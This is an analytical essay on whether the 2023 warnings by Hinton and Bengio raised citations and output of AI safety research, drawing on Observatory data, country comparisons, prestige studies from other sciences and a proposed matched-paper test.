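If the endorsements made AI safety respectable, researchers should have become more willing to cite safety papers, including old ones. Old papers are especially useful evidence because their content has not changed, so if a 2016 paper gains readers in 2024, the reason must lie outside the paper. But citation totals rise for several reasons at once, and the published totals for AI safety do not separate them.

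### Why raw counts mislead

Papers collect citations for years after publication, so any comparison between safety and the rest of AI has to use counts from the same day. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, publishes the largest count of safety articles. In April 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported an average of 16 citations for AI articles published from 2017 to 2022. ETO's average for the same publication years was 17 in May and 21 in December. ETO was also adding articles to its database, so not all of the increase came from the passage of time.

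There are also far more papers that could cite safety work. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports over 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, with growth of 886% over the period. Someone writing about a chatbot's harmful answers will probably cite older safety work whether or not a senior scientist such as Hinton has endorsed the field.

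A common correction is to divide a publication's citations by the world average for its subject, type and year. Science Editor used such a measure for 44,640 publications from 2023 and 2024 with AI terms in their titles. This measure corrects for age, but a safety paper on chatbots would still score well against the average computer science paper because it is about chatbots.

*Matched Control Groups for Modeling Events in Citation Data* (Farys and Wolbring, 2017) identifies two more problems. Databases change what they cover, and the papers that receive attention often already had many citations. Farys and Wolbring recommend comparing each paper with a matched control group, which would suit AI safety well.

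The definition of safety matters even more. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety*, found 3,971 citations for publications from 1995 to June 2025. ETO's figures imply about 569,000 citations for articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, more than 140 times as many. The two counts cover such different sets of papers that a trend in one may not appear in the other.

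### What the Observatory counts

ETO defines AI safety research as work that aims to make AI systems in real-world use do what they are meant to do, with as little harm as possible. This covers alignment, the monitoring and control of AI systems, explainability, bias, and robustness to unusual or malicious inputs. Many researchers study the last three without concern about human extinction.

The definition leaves out research agendas, most research on privacy, and harms that an AI system causes only indirectly, such as the collapse of a government. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), one of the field's best-known papers, sets out five problems for researchers to work on, so the definition might exclude it.

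Because this category includes both AI safety and AI ethics, averaging its citations can hide a change specific to safety, the part that Hinton and Bengio talk about. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted conference papers between 2020 and 2025, while AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%.

ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and wrote rules that predicted those labels, mostly from keywords. They kept rules with a precision of at least 74%, so up to about a quarter of the articles that a rule picked out could be mislabelled. They then used the rules to train a classifier and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in their database. The 74% applies to the rules, not to the final classifier, which ETO acknowledges also produces false positives.

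ETO mentions publication year as an example of the clues behind its classification rules. If the classifier learned to associate recent years with safety research, the figures would show some growth even if there had been none.

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that the Observatory's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. A finding that safety is a small part of AI research could help that funder's case, but the study's wide definition of safety makes the share look larger, so the study is not obviously biased in one direction.

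| | First edition, April 2024 | Second edition, a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Publication years | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 |
| Safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 |
| Growth from first year to last | 315% | 312% |
| Share of AI research | 2% | About 2% |
| Citations per safety article | 33 | 28 |
| Citations per AI article | 16 | 16 |
| Ratio of the two | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The second edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, describes an especially big jump in 2023. The growth figures do not show it clearly. Write N for the number of articles in a year. If both editions used the same data, then

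N₂₀₂₃ / N₂₀₂₂ = (4.12 / 4.15) × (N₂₀₁₈ / N₂₀₁₇)

because growth of 312% means multiplying by 4.12. Output would therefore have grown almost exactly as fast in 2023 as it had in 2018, five years before the endorsements. Either 2018 was also a year of exceptional growth or ETO had revised its data between the editions. A revision is likely to be part of the answer, since moving the window by a single year added 15,000 articles, half the previous six-year total.

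### An advantage older than the endorsements

The safety articles in the first edition were published before the endorsements and averaged 33 citations, about twice as many as the average AI article. ETO counted citations up to about early 2024, so some came after the pause letter, but the endorsements could not plausibly explain the whole difference of 17 citations. That would require more than half of these articles' citations to have arrived in about a year, solely because of the endorsements.

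Safety articles also had less time to collect citations. The number of safety articles grew by 315% from 2017 to 2022, while ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports growth of 121% for AI as a whole. If both grew steadily, the average safety article was about four months newer than the average AI article.

The advantage then shrank from 2.1 to 1.8 in the second edition, which included an extra year of citations made after the endorsements. It would probably have grown if the warnings had made researchers much more willing to cite safety work. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because the second edition also added the many articles published in 2023, which researchers had had little time to read.

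Part of the citation advantage comes from who writes the articles. In the first edition, 40% of safety articles had American authors, compared with 18% of AI articles, and American articles on AI generally get more citations. Articles on explainability probably contribute too, because doctors and engineers who apply AI in their own fields have reason to cite them.

The number of articles also began growing well before 2023. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for publications from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90% of a sample of results were relevant. They found a significant increase from 2015. Interpretability contributed the most, and work on value alignment was growing quickly from a low level. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the increase from 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning was partly responsible.

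Safety's share of AI research was already rising. It grew by a factor of 4.15/2.21, or 1.9, between 2017 and 2022, according to ETO's first-edition figures. A study that compared citations in 2022 and 2024 without allowing for this trend would credit the endorsements with growth that would have happened anyway.

### The United States and China

Safety research grew faster in China than in the United States from 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's latest figures. Hinton, Bengio and the organisers of the open letters mostly gave their warnings in English, so if language had limited who heard them, research should have grown faster in the United States.

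| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Growth in safety articles | 66% | 365% |
| Growth in all AI articles | 35% | 119% |
| Citations per safety article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Citations per AI article | 33.9 | 22.3 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.4 | 1.6 |

If growth was steady, American output rose from about 1,500 safety articles a year to 2,500, and Chinese output from about 460 to 2,100. On those estimates, China added more articles as well as growing faster, so its lower starting point does not fully explain the difference. General growth in Chinese AI research explains some of it, but safety's share of AI articles also doubled in China, compared with a 23% rise in the United States.

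Growth in other countries shows no clear pattern by language in ETO's table. Output grew by 119% in Britain, 137% in Canada and 177% in Australia, compared with 139% in Germany, 176% in Italy and 130% in Japan. Output in Canada, where Hinton and Bengio both live, grew about as much as in Germany.

This is only weak evidence against the endorsements having had an effect. The period from 2019 to 2024 includes more than four years before the pause letter, so most of the gap in growth between the countries could have opened before anyone signed it. ETO also counts only articles in English, and Chinese computer scientists who publish in English can read an English open letter, so the Chinese authors in this table are a poor comparison group.

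The warnings may well have reached China. *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) describes growing Chinese work on the safety of the most advanced models, including tests for "power-seeking", and counts nearly 15 technical papers a month in the six months before publication. That would be about 180 a year, compared with an average of 1,129 a year under ETO's wider definition. The smaller number is closer to the endorsers' concerns, but six months is too short to show when the growth began.

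Changes in ETO's data add more uncertainty. The share of safety articles with American authors fell from 40% in ETO's first edition to 30% in the second and 21% in the latest. The editions cover overlapping periods, so a real decline that steep seems unlikely. ETO has changed how it identifies authors' institutions, which may explain some of the drop. Some articles still have no country listed. If this is more common among recent American articles than older ones, the table understates American growth.

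The higher American citation average is not evidence that the endorsements raised citations either. Chinese safety articles have a larger citation advantage over other Chinese AI articles than American safety articles have over other American ones. If output grew steadily, the Chinese safety articles are also about half a year newer on average, which should have lowered their citations.

A small number of highly cited papers account for most of the citation gap between the United States and China. ETO separately lists the most-cited 10% of each year's safety articles worldwide. American authors wrote 1,643 of these, which average 235 citations each. They make up 14% of American safety articles but receive 68% of the citations. Without them, the average is about 18 for the United States and 14 for China. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford were prominent producers of highly cited work before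 Hinton left Google, so a few well-known laboratories are a simpler explanation for the gap than a warning that Americans could read more easily.

### A test with matched papers

Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks yearly citations to pre-2023 safety papers and compares them with citations to similar papers on other subjects. Open data would make such a study feasible, and most of the method could come from research on scientific prizes.

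1. *Choose the safety papers.* They should all date from before 2023, and the list should not depend on which ones later became famous. Juric and colleagues published their search terms, so an analyst could run them again for papers up to 2019. Papers on value alignment and reward hacking should form one group, and those on explainability and fairness another.

2. *Find a match for each paper.* The match should come from the same year and the same conference or journal, deal with another subject and have a similar citation history. *Going beneath the shoulders of giants* (2019) accepts control papers whose citations after ten years differ by at most 10%. Most safety papers are too young for that, and a single total can also mislead: two papers with 300 citations by 2022 are not alike if one is gaining readers and the other is losing them. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of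 Scientific Topics* (2020) uses a stricter rule for whole topics, matching their growth in each of the ten years before a prize. The analyst should likewise match the papers' citations year by year up to 2022.

3. *Compare the counts before and after May 2023.* OpenAlex's *Work object* describes free data on how many citations each paper received in each of the last ten years. Years with no citations are missing and the analyst has to put the zeros back. Since these are calendar years, 2023 mixes the periods before and after the endorsements, so it is better to leave it out and compare 2022 with 2024. A finer comparison would need the date of every citing paper.

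4. *Remove citations from papers about chatbots.* The analyst should drop every citing paper whose title or abstract mentions chatbots or language models, for the safety papers and their matches alike, and then repeat the comparison.

5. *Try a false date.* If the same method finds a similar effect for May 2021, when there was no wave of endorsements, the matches are not good enough.

For one pair, the result is the safety paper's growth divided by its match's growth:

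R = (S₂₀₂₄ / S₂₀₂₂) / (M₂₀₂₄ / M₂₀₂₂)

Here S is the number of citations to the safety paper in a year and M is the number to its match. An R of 1 means that the safety paper gained nothing beyond what its match did. An example with invented numbers shows how removing the chatbot papers could change the result:

| Citations counted | Paper | 2022 | 2024 | Growth | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Safety paper | 200 | 360 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
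| | Match | 200 | 300 | 1.5 | |
| Without chatbot papers | Safety paper | 190 | 209 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| | Match | 190 | 190 | 1.0 | |

In this example, the safety paper's citations rose by 80%, but the increase falls to 20% after comparison with the matched paper and to 10% after also excluding chatbot papers. One pair is not enough evidence, because one popular survey can lead readers to an old paper. The analyst would need the average over a few hundred pairs.

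The choice of control papers can change the result a great deal. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compares the growth of topics around 3,063 papers submitted to ICLR with the growth around control papers. The ratio was 7.6 with controls from the same year, and 6.3 when the controls also had similar citation counts and acceptance decisions. A simpler analysis with a wider pool of controls gave about 3. Studies of safety papers should therefore use at least two sets of controls, one on language models and one on subjects that chatbots affected less, such as robotics.

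*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would be hard to match with a comparison paper. It appeared as a preprint in June 2016, so the match would have to be another machine-learning preprint from that year. Its first author, Dario Amodei, has since become much better known as the head of Anthropic, and he signed the extinction statement. Extra citations after 2023 could reflect his fame as easily as Hinton's, so the analyst should check whether papers by less famous authors gained as much.

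Removing the chatbot papers would also remove part of any real effect. Someone whom Bengio persuaded to take up safety in 2023 would quite likely have studied a language model, so step 4 would remove that person's citations. The figure without chatbot papers could therefore be too low, while the figure with them is probably too high because it includes people who cited safety work only because they were studying chatbots. Even the lower figure may include people who became interested in AI risk by using ChatGPT and then wrote about robots or policy. To distinguish them from people the endorsements reached, someone would have to ask the authors.

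## What prestige has been shown to do in other sciences

We can't observe how AI safety would have grown without the 2023 warnings. But researchers have measured the effect of prestige in other settings by comparing topics, papers or people that gained some with similar ones that did not. Their results give a rough idea of how much growth the endorsements of AI safety could plausibly explain.

Much of this research starts from the sociologist Robert Merton's 1968 argument that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for work of the same quality. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. The effect is hard to test because eminent scientists may also do better work.

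### Whole topics after a prize or a death

In *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi followed 11,539 research topics after a scientist known for the topic had won a prize. They used 405 prizes awarded in 19 disciplines between 1970 and 2007, and linked each winner to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers. They compared each topic with five topics without a prize from the same discipline, matched on ten years of growth in six measures, including papers, citations and new researchers.

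Ten years after the prize, the winning topics were producing 40% more papers than matched topics and receiving 33% more citations. They also attracted 37% more newcomers, nearly half of whom were publishing for the first time. The gap opened in the first year and widened slowly, reaching 17% to 30% after five years, depending on the measure.

Funding does not seem to explain the growth. In the 2,853 topics with available grant data, funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stayed flat after the prize. AI safety funding, by contrast, rose steeply.

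Jin and colleagues do not claim that the prizes caused the growth. A committee may pick a topic that experts can already see is about to grow quickly, and matching topics on ten years of prior growth would not reveal that. Only 60% of the winning topics outgrew their matches. Growth was larger when the prize rewarded recent work. Hinton's Nobel Prize was for research on neural networks from the 1980s, so the study gives little reason to expect that the prize did much for AI safety.

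Eminent scientists can also keep others out of a subject. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. It used a text-matching program to find the papers closest in content to each scientist's recent articles, which gave 3,076 small subfields, and compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

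After a famous scientist died, their former co-authors published less in the subfield and everyone else published more, by 8.6% on average in the working-paper version by Azoulay and colleagues. Many of the new authors came from other fields, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a famous person on that person's own subject, not because the scientist had used grant panels or journals to shut them out.

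Before 2023, the indifference of senior computer scientists may have similarly discouraged people from working on AI safety. If so, Bengio's change of mind removed an obstacle as well as adding a supporter. But an 8.6% increase is small compared with the growth in safety papers, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. Life scientists mostly work in small, fairly separate subfields, while much of machine learning revolves around a few large companies and the models they release.

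### Single papers and their readers

The cleanest test of the Matthew effect uses papers that a scientist wrote before becoming more prestigious, since later honours cannot have improved them. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) applied this test to 424 scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder. The appointment brings a generous research budget and considerable prestige.

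The study paired 3,636 articles that these scientists had published before their appointment with articles by winners of early-career prizes. The articles in each pair appeared in the same journal in the same year and were cited at nearly the same rate until the appointment. Any later gap in citations should therefore reflect the author's new standing.

The gap was small overall. In the graphs, articles published two or more years before the appointment gained nothing visible. Articles from the year just before it gained 24 extra citations over the next ten years, compared with an average of 68 for their matches, or about 35% more. (Press coverage gives a lower figure: Grant, in *The HHMI Bump*, reports 12% for papers published just before appointment. In the working paper, 12% is the gain for articles written afterwards.)

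A safety paper from 2016 was seven years old when Hinton and Bengio began their warnings, and in the life sciences prestige did little to increase citations to papers of that age. A matched study of early safety papers could therefore easily find no effect, even if the warnings influenced what people wrote next.

Azoulay and colleagues also show that a weaker comparison can easily exaggerate the effect of prestige. For articles written after the appointment, they first matched authors by career record. When they also required the articles to be from the same journal, the apparent gain shrank by more than a third.

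In machine learning, *Position* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) studied popular social media accounts rather than eminent scientists. It examined more than 8,000 papers that AK and Aran Komatsuzaki shared on X between December 2018 and October 2023. Both regularly post new papers to a large audience. The study matched each paper with one from the same year and conference or journal, on a similar subject and with authors of similar standing.

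| Account | Median citations, shared papers | Median citations, matched papers |
|---|---|---|
| AK | 24 | 14 |
| Komatsuzaki | 31 | 12 |

AK and Komatsuzaki may be good at spotting papers that will do well. Weissburg and colleagues tried to correct for this using conference reviewers' scores. Before the correction, sharing raised a paper's chance of being in the more cited half by 19 percentage points and in the top tenth by 9 points. The corrected effects were smaller but still above zero. However, the researchers had scores for both papers in only 939 of 7,222 pairs, and a reviewer's score may not reflect whatever made AK notice a paper. Weissburg and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of tweets about papers, which found no significant effect on citations.

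The strongest evidence that a famous name changes judgements comes from an experiment by Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), *Nobel and novice*. They sent 3,299 invitations to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known colleague at the same university. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's and some saw neither. For the main comparison, the invitation named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to take part.

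| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Smith's name also made reviewers more likely to agree that the subject was worth investigating, although every reviewer read about the same subject. Of the findings in these studies, this one comes closest to measuring respectability.

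The experiment used one paper, one journal and one laureate, and the reviewers knew they were in a study, though not what it was about. Other kinds of status may matter less. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports little sign that reviewers of abstracts favoured prestigious countries and institutions. Reviewers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS normally do not see the authors' names, so a laureate's name could help a safety paper there only indirectly, for example by making its subject seem more important.

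### How a public warning differs

All five studies concern prestige attached to someone's own work or to a particular paper. Hinton and Bengio instead lent their prestige to a subject on which they had published little, by describing a danger.

| Study | Route it tests | Main difference from a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, prizes | Recruitment and respectability | A prize rewards success in a topic, while a warning points to an unsolved problem |
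| Azoulay and colleagues, deaths | Recruitment of outsiders | A death removes a rival, and nobody urges others to enter the field |
| Azoulay and colleagues, appointments | Respectability, through citations | An appointment honours the author and leaves the subject's standing as it was |
| Huber and colleagues, names | Respectability, through reviewers | The laureate wrote the paper, so the name is some evidence of its quality |
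| Weissburg and colleagues, accounts | Readers' attention | A post directs readers to one paper and need not make its topic seem important |

None of the five studies tests whether a scientist's prestige can influence a minister or a philanthropist. The finding that NIH grants stayed flat comes closest, but NIH chooses among proposals with the help of expert panels, whereas a minister can announce a new institute in a speech.

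A warning also contains an argument. Someone convinced by Hinton's reasons would have responded to them as well as to his fame. Studies of prizes and famous names do not measure that response, so they may understate what the endorsements did. But a warning can also put people off. A student might conclude that a problem that frightens Hinton is too hard for a thesis, whereas a prize is a sign that the topic leads to a good career.

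### A rough calculation

The prize study measured the growth of whole topics, so it is the most useful of the five for judging scale. Suppose that the endorsements raised the number of safety papers by 40%, as the prizes appeared to do. By 2025, safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences was between 2.2 and 4 times what the prior trend would have given. (The prize study counts papers and this measure is a share, but safety is a small enough part of the total that the difference hardly matters.)

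Causes of growth usually multiply. If prestige multiplies the number of papers by 1.4 and everything else multiplies it by r, an excess growth of 2.2 means that

1.4 × r = 2.2, so r = 1.57

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to give each cause a share:

ln(1.4) / ln(2.2) = 0.336 / 0.788 = 43%

ln(1.4) / ln(4) = 0.336 / 1.386 = 24%

So prestige would explain between about a quarter and two-fifths of the excess, with the smaller share applying if the excess was larger.

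Using the logarithm avoids having to choose which cause to count first. In 2025 the three conferences accepted 744 safety papers, 2.2 times the roughly 340 implied by the trend. If prestige is counted first, its 40% effect raises 340 to 476, which adds 136 papers, or a third of the excess of about 400. If it is counted last, removing the same 40% effect lowers 744 to 531, a loss of 213 papers, or just over half of the excess. The logarithmic answer lies between these two shares.

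The next table varies the assumed effect.

| Assumed gain from prestige | Share of the excess, if it is 2.2 | Share of the excess, if it is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 7% |
| 20% | 23% | 13% |
| 40% | 43% | 24% |
| 60% | 60% | 34% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 88% | 50% |

These figures illustrate the scale and do not estimate what happened, because the 40% comes from a different kind of event in other sciences. It is probably also too high for 2025, because it describes the tenth year after a prize and 2025 was only two years after the pause letter. Averaged over the ten years, the gain in the prize study's main regression was about 24%, and some of that may reflect the committees' skill in choosing topics. The 10% and 20% rows are therefore a fairer match for 2025, and in those rows other causes account for most of the growth.

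The effect could be larger here, though, because Hinton and Bengio are far better known than most winners of those 405 prizes, they gave their warnings within weeks of each other, and newspapers around the world reported them. The table shows how strong the effect would have to be. Even a doubling would leave half of the excess unexplained if the true excess is 4.

Safety also grew differently from the prizewinning topics. Those topics outgrew their matched topics gradually over ten years, while safety's excess came in a single jump in 2024, at least on the trend that gives 2.2. If the endorsements had worked as prizes do, the excess should have been small in 2024 and kept growing.

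### The threshold argument

A good objection to this calculation is that support from eminent scientists may do little for a subject that is already respectable and a great deal for one that people are embarrassed to study. If so, an average over thousands of topics is a poor guide to AI safety.

Suppose that 1,000 researchers are privately interested in safety, but each will publish on it only if the share of colleagues who take it seriously reaches a certain threshold. A famous scientist's warning raises that share from 20% to 30%. If the researchers' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the number willing to publish rises from 200 to 300. If instead 600 of them have a threshold of 25% and the other 400 are spread evenly, the same warning raises the number from 80 to 720.

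The prize study could easily miss such a case. If one topic in 50 quadrupled its output after a prize and the others grew by 35%, the average gain would still be 40%. The study also probably contains few topics at a threshold, since each winner had already published at least ten papers on the topic and impressed a prize committee.

The other studies lend the argument some support. In the appointments study, the gain for articles published in the year before appointment varied a good deal:

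- Articles on newer ideas gained about 2.3 extra citations a year, against 0.8 for articles on older ones.
- Articles in less prestigious journals gained about twice as much as those in more prestigious journals.
- Investigators who had few citations for that elite group gained 2.9 a year, and the well-cited ones only 0.3.

Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the same rise in status may help scientists of lower standing much more, though their own sample contained only successful scientists. In 2022, AI safety was fairly new to the main conferences and many of its researchers were young, so it resembled the cases with the larger gains. In the reviewing experiment, Huber and colleagues found that a famous name can change opinions about whether a subject deserves study at all, and the threshold argument depends on that kind of judgement.

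But AI safety had already gained some acceptance before the endorsements, as the 2022 NeurIPS workshop on existential risk shows. If a taboo remained, it was presumably strongest for the idea that an AI system might deceive its developers or escape their control. Few of the later conference papers were about that, and most dealt with subjects that were already easier to defend to a sceptical colleague.

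Chatbots could also have carried researchers over the same threshold. After using GPT-4, a professor might have found it less embarrassing to discuss loss of control, whatever Hinton thought. Both chatbots and endorsements may even have been necessary. In the example with 600 researchers who require 25%, suppose that chatbots had raised acceptance from 10% to 20% and the endorsements then raised it to 30%. Those 600 people would have stayed out if Hinton and Bengio had kept quiet or if OpenAI had released nothing, so there would be no single correct way to divide the growth between the two causes.

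Huber and colleagues' design could test the argument more directly. Researchers would read the same proposal for a safety project and rate whether the subject is worth studying. Half of them would also see a note that a Turing laureate considers the problem urgent. The experiment would need one proposal on an established subject, such as adversarial robustness, and one on a subject that many colleagues still find odd, such as AI systems that scheme against their developers. If the threshold argument is right, the laureate's opinion should change the ratings of the second proposal much more than those of the first.
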